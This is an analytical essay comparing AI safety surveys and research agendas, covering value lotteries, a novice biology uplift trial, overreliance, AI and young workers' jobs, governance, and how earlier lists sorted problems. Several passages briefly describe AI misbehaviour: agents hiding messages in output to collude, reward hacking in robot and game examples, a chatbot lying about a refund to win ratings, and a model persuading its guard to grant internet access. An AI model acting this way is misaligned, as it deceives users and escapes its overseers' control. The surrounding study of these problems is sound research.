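If developers handle conflicts between values badly, a small group of them may impose its values on everyone else. The survey cites two studies that hint at this. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to psychological tasks most resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3's answers on issues such as gun control were closer to dominant American values than to those of other countries. Both studies used models that are now old, and a resemblance doesn't show that anyone chose it. But the survey's criticism is partly that developers often make such decisions implicitly. Public participation could help, although a company can consult people and then ignore what they say.

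### Lotteries

In 2021, Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available computers and not because it is better than its rivals. Anwar and colleagues think values may face a similar technical lottery, in which the winners are those that developers can easily measure or train for. They describe three related lotteries:

- **Methods:** developers choose a way of teaching values because it is convenient. It is often easier to collect choices between two answers than demonstrations by experts, which favours RLHF.
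- **Profitability:** methods that make money sooner let the companies using them hire more people and buy more computing power, so these methods gain ground.
- **Platformability:** methods that make a model more usable as an intermediary for other tasks spread along with the model.

The survey gives honesty as an example of a value that receives less attention. According to Anwar and colleagues, developers generally concentrate on the other two standard values, helpfulness and harmlessness, because honesty costs more to evaluate and is less technically tractable.

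The time evaluation takes could cause this by itself. Suppose a company's model answers questions about medicines, and the company has 60 hours of evaluators' time for each value. An evaluator needs two minutes to judge whether an answer is helpful, but half an hour to check its claims against medical sources. The company gets 1,800 judgements of helpfulness and 120 of honesty. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judgements, so if individual judgements vary equally, the error is nearly four times as large for honesty ($\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$). If a new version of the model were slightly more helpful and slightly less honest, the company might detect the gain but miss the loss. It could then release that version without anyone having decided that honesty matters less.

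Even half an hour of checking may not reveal that an answer is misleading. Every sentence can be accurate while the whole leaves a false impression, and an evaluator who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice what is missing.

The flattery in GPT-4o fits this pattern, since users' thumbs-up ratings are cheap to collect.

Still, the survey's only evidence about honesty is one citation from 2022, and it gives no figures on how much effort companies put into each value. Lotteries are also hard to prove, because that would require knowing which values developers would have chosen if all of them had been equally easy to measure. Anwar and colleagues ask how large the effect is and whether developers could find workable proxies for values they can't encode directly (question 140), though a proxy for honesty would itself be open to reward hacking.

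It is also hard to check which values a model has ended up with. Researchers usually ask it moral or political questions and infer its values from the answers. But the answers can change with the wording of the questions, and a model that can adopt many personas may have no stable values. According to the survey, tests based on realistic uses, such as recruitment decisions, should reveal more.

### Doubts about "value alignment"

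Anwar and colleagues end their discussion of this challenge by questioning whether "value alignment" is the right way to frame the problem. Philosophers disagree about what values are, whether any are universal and how they apply to particular actions. Even values that everyone accepts are hard to turn into rules, because what they require depends on the context. The phrase may also mislead people into expecting a technological solution to a problem that needs other remedies. And it encourages researchers to study AI systems in isolation, when people may use them to exercise power over others.

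Philosophers' disagreement is probably the weakest of these reasons. Courts and hospitals make defensible decisions without a settled theory of value, and developers could too.

The point about power is much harder to answer. A welfare office's model could weigh every claim exactly as the public thinks fair, and a claimant might still be unable to find out why it rejected her, appeal to a person, or vote out whoever installed it. Further training would not give her these things. The survey concludes that value alignment may not be enough on its own and asks for alternative or complementary ways to frame the problem (question 144), but it doesn't develop one.

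### Misuse and the biology trial

Many of the abilities that make language models useful to the public also make them useful to criminals and oppressive governments. The danger that Anwar and colleagues describe comes mostly from models lowering the cost and skill needed to cause harm. For example, automated censorship has relied mainly on matching keywords, which people can evade with careful phrasing. A language model could recognise criticism that contains no forbidden word, and do so across millions of messages.

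Defences can also be misused. The survey suggests that people living under censorship could hide messages in a model's ordinary-looking output. In its challenge about groups of agents, it treats the same technique as a danger, because agents could use it to collude.

The fear about biological weapons is that a model could make up for a novice's lack of training. By early 2024, some studies had found that people with little background could use models to make progress towards a pathogen, while others had found models no more helpful than an internet search. The studies were small and inconclusive, and Anwar and colleagues wanted researchers to run such studies in real laboratories.

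In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use language models. These were the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model.

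Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models appeared to help more with parts of the work. In cell culture, the first core task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

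The headline result is weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from a completion rate of 6.6% to about 12%. An increase of that size could matter a lot if the task were making a weapon. The pooled estimate makes a very large effect on the average novice unlikely, but it provides little evidence about skilled users or later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone without institutional support would have to do.

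### Trust and overreliance

Anwar and colleagues use "trustworthiness" to mean assurance that a model will perform reliably and won't accidentally harm its user. They discuss bias, uneven performance and privacy. Besides keeping names and addresses out of answers, privacy here requires an assistant that deals with several people not to repeat what one of them said if a sensible person would keep it private. Models in 2024 often did repeat such things.

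The most distinctly social problem in this challenge is overreliance. Users who trust a model too much may not check its answers, or may follow them even when they contradict what the users already know. The survey mentions an American lawyer who cited a case that ChatGPT had made up. Models can give plausible reasons for wrong answers, which makes such mistakes easier. Warnings help at first, but users get used to them. Long-term use might also weaken skills such as writing. Earlier research found that people can pick up a biased system's errors and keep making them after they stop using it.

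One open question is whether people get better at judging a model's reliability as they use it more (question 162). The biology trial has some relevant data. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them. Those with models had good reason to doubt them, since Hong and colleagues report that the models frequently suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

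Experience seems to have made these users less optimistic, but they may not have become better at spotting errors. Someone can lose faith in a model generally and still accept a particular wrong answer. To measure overreliance properly, researchers would have to record whether each answer was right and whether the user accepted it, so they could tell whether users were rejecting the wrong answers or just rejecting more answers of every kind.

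### Work

Past technology destroyed jobs but also made people richer, and their spending created new jobs. Anwar and colleagues give three reasons why language models might break this pattern. Jobs could disappear faster than workers can retrain. A smaller share of the new wealth could go to labour, and wages could fall even as the economy grows. And if machines did virtually all work, wages would fall to the cost of running the machines. If a machine could do an accountant's job for $5 an hour, few employers would pay an accountant more.

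Developers and employers have some influence over the outcome. A system that advises call-centre staff makes them more productive, while one that answers the calls replaces them. The survey also raises the less familiar danger that automation could take away skilled employees' power to refuse to build things they think are wrong (question 176). Technology workers used that power when they protested against Project Maven, a US military AI programme.

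The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used the payroll company ADP's records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% in July 2025.

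The 19% is a relative decline, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10% in the others, which left it about 19% lower in relative terms ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). The gap seems to come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which supports the survey's distinction between helping workers and replacing them. Base pay has changed much less than employment, so there is little sign yet of the fall in wages that the survey warns of.

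Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no effect in government survey data. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

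Both findings could be correct, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a restaurant lowers employment in an exposed occupation without raising unemployment. The two papers are harder to reconcile on timing. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 might be the first year in which AI use at work was widespread enough for effects on graduates to be detectable. If so, most of the payroll gap needs another explanation, because the gap had already reached 15% a year earlier.

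Remote work is the main rival explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release. He thinks remote work is a more likely cause. The same report describes a New York Fed analysis that found companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

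Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, respond that the gap remains after they control for remote work and rising interest rates. They add that exposed young workers had only returned to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen well below it. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was in wide use, and that the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, not causal. AI may well have made it harder for some young people to start a career, but this evidence can't separate its effect from those of other factors, and it doesn't show job losses on the scale warned of in the survey.

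### Governance

Anwar and colleagues begin with obstacles to any kind of regulation. One is competition between developers. Most might prefer to be careful, but if one cuts corners to release a model sooner, the others face pressure to do the same. Governments also tend to move more slowly than the technology, and large companies can influence the rules through lobbying and the research they fund. Even the biology trial received funding from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

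Governments can intervene early, for example by controlling the computing power that training requires, or late, by banning particular uses. Early rules may prevent a dangerous system from existing, but they can also block harmless uses. Late rules are more precise, but they miss some routes to harm, and skilled offenders can hide their identities. The survey describes computing power as one of the more promising targets because compliance may be easier to verify, though developers might escape scrutiny by spreading training over many ordinary computers. It takes no position on whether governments should slow AI progress (question 183). A pause could leave time for safety research, but critics replied that researchers would fit their work too closely to the models that existed when the pause began.

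According to the survey, most efforts to govern language models in early 2024 were ill-defined, voluntary or both. Some safety commitments are now mandatory for companies that want to sell in the EU or Illinois. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, including by fining them. Illinois has also passed an audit law.

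Laws can require a company to let auditors in, but they do less about the survey's first obstacle, which is that regulators need audit tools they can trust. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues judged existing tools too unreliable to give meaningful assurance outside very narrow contexts. The problem remained in June 2026, when METR could not robustly measure what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

An audit also doesn't settle who is responsible for harm after release. When an agent causes damage, the fault might lie with the user who gave the instruction, the business that deployed the agent or the developer that trained it. The developer is often best placed to find and fix a flaw, but may have commercial reasons not to disclose it. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download may have no practical way to prevent misuse. Anwar and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility among these parties,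 but leave open how a court should decide each party's share.

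## Other surveys that divided the same problems differently

Between 2023 and 2026, several other groups surveyed much the same problems. Some sorted them by stage of development, by the future they hoped for, or by what a regulator would need, while others sorted problems within a single research method. The groups overlapped; Stephen Casper, for example, was an author of both main surveys and contributed to later ones on governance, interpretability and global research priorities. Since the same people sorted problems differently for different readers, many of the differences probably reflect each survey's purpose rather than disagreement about AI.

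### Sorting by stage

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) wrote *AI Alignment* for beginners as well as researchers. Most of them were at Peking University, and they also run a website with tutorials and collections of papers. Their survey covers results as well as open problems, so it is closer to a conventional review than the two main surveys are.

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* divides the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment means training a system to meet a set of requirements. Backward alignment means checking whether the system meets them and governing how people develop and use it.

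Forward alignment includes learning from feedback, as in RLHF, and learning under distribution shift, which means behaving well when inputs differ from those in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran to the end and ignored it. Better feedback on the original levels would not have helped, because running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward there. Backward alignment consists of assurance, such as safety tests and interpretability, and governance by states, companies and outside bodies such as auditors.

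The two halves form a loop. Suppose a company requires its pharmacy chatbot never to recommend more than the maximum dose of a drug, and trains it to comply. The chatbot passes its tests in English but fails in Polish, so the company adds Polish to its requirements and trains the chatbot again. A new law could also change the requirements. Ji and colleagues want developers to repeat this cycle until the system is aligned enough. They also want testing before, during and after training, so "backward" does not mean that checking comes last.

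The survey contrasts its headings, learning from feedback and distribution shift, with the popular division into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the stated objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the system's behaviour matches the stated objective. Critics have called those terms ambiguous. Learning from feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment and distribution shift to inner alignment, but the newer headings describe what researchers actually do.

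Ji and colleagues also name four objectives, which they abbreviate as RICE:

- **Robustness:** the system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- **Controllability:** people can direct it and intervene when needed.
- **Ethicality:** it respects moral standards and social norms.

A table in the survey matches about two dozen research directions to these objectives. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail, mainly serves robustness, while RLHF mainly serves controllability and ethicality. The table is less useful for policy because it lists all four as main objectives of every kind of governance. It doesn't show, for example, whether an international agreement would do more for robustness than a company's own rules.

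Ji and colleagues include governance as one of the four parts of their framework, but they place malicious use and races between developers on the boundary of alignment. They reason that a model that helps a criminal as requested is aligned with its user. Anwar and colleagues define alignment by the developer's intentions, so the same model would be misaligned if its developer had wanted it to refuse. Whether misuse counts as an alignment problem therefore depends partly on whose intentions define alignment.

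*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also sorts problems by stage, but for an audience of governments and companies. A committee of eight drafted the document, drawing on surveys including those by Anwar and Ji. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in Singapore in April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments. This process shows which priorities a large and varied group could accept, but not whether the grouping is the most useful.

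The document divides the work into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Together they are meant to provide defence in depth, in which each layer of protection may catch what another misses. Development follows the usual order of safety engineering, in which engineers specify what the system should do, build it and verify that it meets the specification. They also have to validate the specification, because a system can meet a bad one.

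The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. For example, a separate filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is part of development if the system includes the filter, but looks more like control if the system is only the language model.

Song and colleagues exclude policy research, although they say technical solutions are not sufficient for safety. They treat social effects mainly as things to measure, and their section on risk assessment recommends field tests of how AI affects work, inequality, polarisation, mental health and education. That section could help a researcher study whether a chatbot harms lonely users, but not decide what the law should do about it.

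*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the new edition, followed a second conference in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. It makes societal resilience, previously a subsection of control, a fourth area. Bengio and colleagues explain that growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new area covers preparing for and responding to failures, for example by patching software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents.

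The survey also includes an index by policy area, which shows how widely sorting by stage can scatter the work on one danger. For biological weapons, tests of how much a model helps an attacker are under assessment; filtering training data and getting models to forget dangerous knowledge are under development; and screening orders for synthetic DNA is under resilience. An official responsible for biosecurity can use the index to find all of this in one place.

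A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing them, including limiting their access to what they need and making sure people can interrupt them. Like the report it accompanies, it groups these by stage: design, testing and operation. Anwar and colleagues had spread the problems of agents over all three of their categories.

Bengio and colleagues leave policy research out of the main report. Yet they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Much of the work left in preventing similar incidents therefore concerns incentives and accountability, which they recommend but do not treat as research topics.

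### Starting from a goal

Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, start with the outcome they want. Their paper reviews a list from AI2050, a $125 million programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The programme asks people to imagine that it is 2050, that AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, and to say which problems humanity must have solved along the way. The list has ten:

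1. developing general capabilities
2. assuring the performance of AI systems and their training processes
3. aligning systems' goals with human goals
4. enabling great applications in real life
5. addressing economic disruption
6. ensuring that everyone can participate
7. deploying AI in a socially responsible way
8. addressing geopolitical disruption
9. promoting sound governance
10. managing the philosophical disruption for people who live with AI

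The last six problems are largely social, compared with five of the 18 challenges in the survey by Anwar and colleagues. Problems 1 and 4 are about making AI more capable or useful, which safety surveys usually leave out. Both editions of the Singapore Consensus, for example, cover only work that makes AI more trustworthy, not work that merely makes it more powerful. The AI2050 list includes capabilities because of its starting question, by which the outcome would fall short if nobody had used AI to develop new medicines by 2050, even if no system had ever caused an accident.

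The list also separates reliable performance from alignment. A model that misses tumours on images from an unfamiliar scanner fits best under problem 2, and one that pursues a goal nobody gave it fits under problem 3. Anwar and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that an aligned model can still get a calculation wrong, but they don't use it to divide their challenges.

The paper covers research only up to January 2023, and Leech and colleagues predicted that many of their claims about AI's limitations could be invalid within a year or two. Their claim that most systems completely lacked long time horizons is no longer consistent with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The headings remain more relevant than the claims because they describe goals, such as governing AI well, that a society will need to meet whatever the systems can do.

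But a heading as broad as "sound governance" is hard to work on, because it covers too much for a dissertation. Leech and colleagues discuss whether their problems are "wicked", a term planners use for social problems that people can't state definitively, let alone solve. They are hopeful about partial solutions to more precisely stated versions.

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) state one part of the governance problem much more precisely by asking which technical tools and analysis people would need to govern AI effectively. The paper has 33 authors, but only the two lead authors necessarily endorse all of it. Song and colleagues later drew on the paper for the Singapore Consensus.

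Reuel and colleagues arrange the problems in a grid. The rows are capacities, such as assessing an AI system, gaining access to it, verifying claims about it and keeping it secure. The columns are targets: data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Two more capacities apply to every target: turning laws and principles into technical requirements, and monitoring how AI development as a whole is changing.

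A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than a certain amount of computing power. A cloud company helping to enforce such a rule would have to recognise large training runs without invading its customers' privacy. A customer could hide a run by adding irrelevant computation or splitting the work between several providers. The grid lists reliably classifying computing jobs in these conditions as an open problem under assessment of computing power.

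A poor technical definition can also create a loophole. In October 2022, the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia's A800 complied with the limits but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it sold well in China until the US updated the rules a year later. Reuel and colleagues therefore want to know which properties of a chip, such as its memory or the speed of its connections to other chips, determine how useful it is for AI.

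Removing harmful data from a public dataset can show people where to find it. One large dataset consists of links to images. If its maintainers simply deleted the links to illegal images, anyone could find those links by comparing the old and new versions. The open problem is how to remove such data without pointing people to it, while still letting outsiders check the changes.

Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly makes AI systems safer, unless it also supports governance, and they avoid judging which policies are desirable. They warn against techno-solutionism, meaning reliance on technical fixes for problems that are partly about values, and say that solving every problem in their grid would not solve AI governance. Some of the tools could also do harm. For example, hardware that lets a regulator detect secret training runs might also let a government spy on people who use the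 same chips legitimately.

### The three-part division inside one method

Like the 2023 survey of human feedback, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers a single line of research, the attempt to explain how a neural network computes its answers. The non-profit Apollo Research combined the views of authors from companies, universities and other organisations into the survey for Schmidt Sciences, another organisation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

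The survey has three parts: methods and foundations, applications, and "socio-technical" problems. This only partly matches the 2024 survey, which separates scientific understanding from methods. Sharkey and colleagues reasonably combine the two. To explain a network, researchers divide it into components, work out what each does and test the explanation. They can't easily do this neuron by neuron, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Finding better components is a practical task, but it also depends on a theory of how networks represent information, and researchers don't yet have a solid one.

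The applications part is organised by what people want to use these explanations for, such as monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning or predicting its behaviour in new situations. Social questions come last and are of two quite different kinds.

Some of the problems are about using interpretability to support laws. EU data protection law, for example, gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and interpretability could make these explanations easier to obtain. Tools that find memorised text inside a model could help enforce copyright. Reuel and colleagues would probably class these problems as technical governance.

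The other problems are about the research field itself. Researchers disagree about whether the aim is understanding for its own sake or practical results. Some critics say they compare interpretability tools only with one another. Such comparisons can't show whether a simple filter on a model's output catches as much bad behaviour as an elaborate tool that reads its internal activity. Companies influence much of the research and may publish selectively. Sharkey and colleagues also cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which argued against regulation in 2023 by falsely claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem.

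The 2024 survey uses "sociotechnical" mostly for AI's effects on society and how society should respond. In the interpretability survey, much of the sociotechnical part is about how money and unclear goals affect the research. These problems belong there, since anyone relying on an interpretability result should know who paid for it and what the researchers compared it with. But that part doesn't cover jobs or inequality, which readers of the 2024 survey might expect to find under the same label.

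### Whose values?

Casper and colleagues treat the question of whose values a model should follow mainly as a flaw in the reward model, and Anwar and colleagues make it a challenge of its own. The other surveys put it in yet other places:

| Survey | Where the question belongs | What it becomes there |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | All four parts, under the objective of ethicality | How to teach a model moral values, check that it has them and combine the preferences of different people |
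| Leech and colleagues | No heading of its own; closest to alignment with human goals (3) and participation (6) | Which human goals a system should share, and who takes part |
| Reuel and colleagues | Assessment of data | Whether the preference data used in finetuning are representative, diverse or neutral, and how they affect the model |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Socio-technical problems | How to find a value such as fairness inside a model when people define it differently |
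| Song and colleagues | Development, under specification | How to manage disagreement in a way people accept, for example by voting |
| Bengio and colleagues | Development, under specification | The same, with more attention to law and to the limits of technical solutions |

In most of these places, the question becomes a task for a technical researcher, which leaves part of it out. For instance, Reuel and colleagues ask whether preference data should be representative or neutral, but a company could achieve either and still have decided alone which to pursue.

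The entry for interpretability shows a different limit. Even a complete explanation of a model's calculations wouldn't show which definition of fairness a bank should use. Suppose a bank uses a model to choose among 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, and the model picks exactly the people who would repay, 60 in one group and 40 in the other. The model is fair if fairness means equal error rates, since it makes no errors in either group, but unfair if fairness means equal approval rates.

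Ji and colleagues spread the question most widely, and their answer is somewhat inconsistent. They define ethicality partly as following "global moral standards", but concede that universally consistent human values may not exist. They suggest starting from values that many cultures share, such as the ten that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified in surveys of 20 countries, though they note that these findings may not hold for other times and cultures.

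Both editions of the Singapore Consensus describe disagreement about how AI should behave as "fundamentally unsolvable" and recommend accepted procedures for managing it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a warning about "pluralism washing". They write that technical ways of accommodating many viewpoints fail to address deeper problems of bias and power, and can distract from them. Anwar and colleagues had made a similar point about power in 2024. The warning now appears in a document about technical research, next to the methods in question, so the researchers developing those methods are likely to see it.

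### What each principle brings together

Sorting by stage suits developers because they can see what they could do before training, before release and afterwards. Ji and colleagues' loop also connects what testers find with what the next version should learn. The drawback of sorting by stage is that one danger ends up under several headings, as biological weapons do in the Singapore Consensus.

A list that starts from a good outcome in 2050 includes jobs, geopolitics and alignment together, so a funder can see whether any of them is getting too little money. But it separates problems that need the same tools. Reliable tests would help with assuring performance, aligning goals and governing AI, so a funder who treated these as separate programmes might pay for the same research three times.

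Reuel and colleagues' grid makes it easy for specialists to find useful work. They also list the relevant sections by professional background, so a cryptographer can quickly find problems such as proving what data a developer used without revealing the data. However, the grid separates the tools for enforcing a rule from the debate over whether the rule is good. A cryptographer who follows the list could spend years helping to enforce a policy without reading the arguments against it.

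Sharkey and colleagues cover one method, so their survey gives that method's practitioners a detailed account of the obstacles they face. The survey is less useful to someone who wants to detect deception in a model by whatever means work best, since the rival approaches are mostly in other surveys.

Several of these surveys also group their material a second way. Ji and colleagues include a table arranged by objective, Reuel and colleagues include a reading list arranged by profession, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes an index arranged by policy area. A second grouping is easy to add, and it means the main one doesn't have to suit every reader, but it only helps with problems the survey already includes. The Singapore Consensus index has an entry on agents in the economy, but the priorities listed there are about making agents reliable and secure, not about what happens to the people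 whose work they take over.

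## How the grouping differs from lists made before language models

Researchers had been publishing lists of safety problems for eight years when the 2024 survey came out. The 2016 list was mostly about machines that learn by trial and error, such as robots and game players. Three more lists appeared in 2021, after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 but before ChatGPT. Two of them were about language models, so only the 2016 list strictly predates language models.

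Anwar and colleagues claim that language models bring many challenges that earlier lists don't discuss. This matters to anyone choosing a problem to work on, because people have probably already tried the obvious solutions to old problems.

### Accidents sorted by cause

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Public discussion at the time often concerned superintelligent machines with the wrong goals. Amodei and colleagues thought this made the debate needlessly speculative, and wanted problems that people could experiment on straight away. They left out privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, though they supported work on them.

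They sort accidents by what went wrong in the design, and illustrate each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer chose the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
| | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it can't see through, because its reward depends on seeing no mess |
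| The right objective is too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because it can't keep asking people what they have lost |
| The objective is right, but the system is still learning or has learned from poor data | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| | Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor with methods that are only safe in an office |

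Their discussion of side effects shows the kind of research they wanted. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses one point for every second it takes. The direct route takes four seconds but breaks a vase, and a detour takes six. The robot gets 6 points for the direct route and 4 for the detour, so it breaks the vase. The designer could take off points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. A more general idea is to penalise any change to the room:

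$$R = 10 - t - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0)$$

Here $t$ is the time in seconds, $s_0$ is the state of the room at the start, $s_i$ is its state now, and $d$ measures how different the two are. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If a broken vase counts as a difference of 1 (ignoring the box, which moves either way), any $\lambda$ above 2 makes the detour the better choice.

Amodei and colleagues call this idea very naive, because the robot would also resist changes that other people make. With $\lambda = 3$, if somebody moves a chair and this also counts as 1, the robot gains by putting the chair back, as long as that takes less than three seconds. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot then loses no points for the moved chair, but it's hard to say what "nothing" means for a robot that is holding a heavy box.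 The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan might count as no change or as constant change.

They also considered penalising the robot for having influence over its surroundings. One existing measure, empowerment, is based on how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future surroundings. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not.

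In all five problems, a designer has some task in mind, even if only a vague one, and an accident is a gap between that task and what the system does.

### Problems sorted by task

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts problems by what researchers need to do about them. Its four tasks are robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list.

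Robustness means withstanding hazards, including rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, has to obey a stop sign at a junction but ignore one printed on a shirt. Monitoring means finding hazards, such as backdoors, misplaced confidence, dishonest answers and abilities the designers haven't noticed. Alignment means giving systems objectives that reflect human values and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. Alignment failed in one boat-racing game, where an AI player got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

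Systemic safety is about the circumstances in which people use AI. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with nuclear weapons, which were reliable as a technology but became especially dangerous in the Cold War because of misunderstandings and political turmoil. They propose using machine learning to defend computers, for example by detecting intruders and repairing insecure code. They also propose building tools that help leaders make decisions by forecasting events and pointing out things the leaders may have overlooked.

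Both "systemic" projects consist of building software, although the term sounds close to "sociotechnical". Hendrycks and colleagues say that policy and governance will be integral to safety, but they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers and chose the projects to suit them. A lawyer or an economist would find much less to work on in these projects than in the five sociotechnical challenges of the 2024 survey.

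Sorting by task also spreads a single cause over several headings. Reward hacking is one problem in the 2016 list. The 2021 list puts it under alignment but puts most of the remedies under other headings. Building a reward model with fewer exploitable errors falls under robustness, and catching a system that exploits the remaining errors falls under monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this overlap because they want several layers of protection in case one fails.

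### Two lists about language models

Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems which only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, usually have limited potential for harm. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They argue that a system that can only produce text can still deceive or manipulate people. A capable system might even persuade the person guarding it to give it internet access.

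Kenton and colleagues trace bad behaviour to mistakes in how designers specify a system, and they group these mistakes under three headings:

- **Data:** web text contains errors and prejudices, and future models may learn from the output of older ones and become too confident in it.
- **Training process:** a system that earns rewards for accurate predictions, and whose predictions affect events, may learn to make them come true.
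- **Distributional shift:** designers may not have considered how the system should behave in unfamiliar situations. GPT-3, for instance, often answered nonsense questions as if they made sense.

They also define deception without reference to intent, because nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system intends something. Roughly, a system deceives a person if the person responds in a way that would make sense if something false were true, and the response benefits the system. For example, a support chatbot might falsely tell a customer that it has issued a refund, and receive a higher reward when the customer gives it five stars. This counts as deception even if the chatbot has no beliefs. If the chatbot gains nothing from the false statement, it counts as an error. The distinction is practical because designers can change what a system is rewarded for.

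Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, list 21 risks in six areas:

1. discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
2. information hazards, such as leaks of private data
3. misinformation
4. malicious uses
5. harms from conversation, such as misplaced trust in a humanlike chatbot
6. automation, unequal access and environmental damage

They describe how the harm in each area arises, and their account of discrimination differs sharply from the 2016 idea of an accident. A language model learns to reflect human language, including its prejudices, so successful training can itself cause harm. In one study they cite, GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of test cases.

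The two papers came from DeepMind and share four authors. Kenton and colleagues set aside misuse, uneven performance for different groups, undue trust and job losses, all of which Weidinger and colleagues cover. Weidinger and colleagues leave out risks that depend on abilities several years away, and refer readers to Kenton and colleagues for some of them. The 2024 survey covers both kinds of risk. One of its authors, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had worked on Weidinger and colleagues' list of social harms.

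### Where the old problems went

This table matches the main problems in the earlier lists to challenges in the 2024 survey:

| Earlier list | Problem | Challenge in the 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Negative side effects | Agents |
| | Reward hacking | Agents |
| | Scalable oversight | Evaluation |
| | Distributional shift | Mainly finetuning |
| | Safe exploration | None |
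| Hendrycks and colleagues | Adversarial robustness | Jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| | Backdoors | Poisoning and backdoors |
| | Unexpected abilities | Estimating capabilities; effects of scale |
| | Values that are hard to specify | Values |
| | Machine learning for cybersecurity | None; misuse covers the threat |
| | Tools for better decisions | None |
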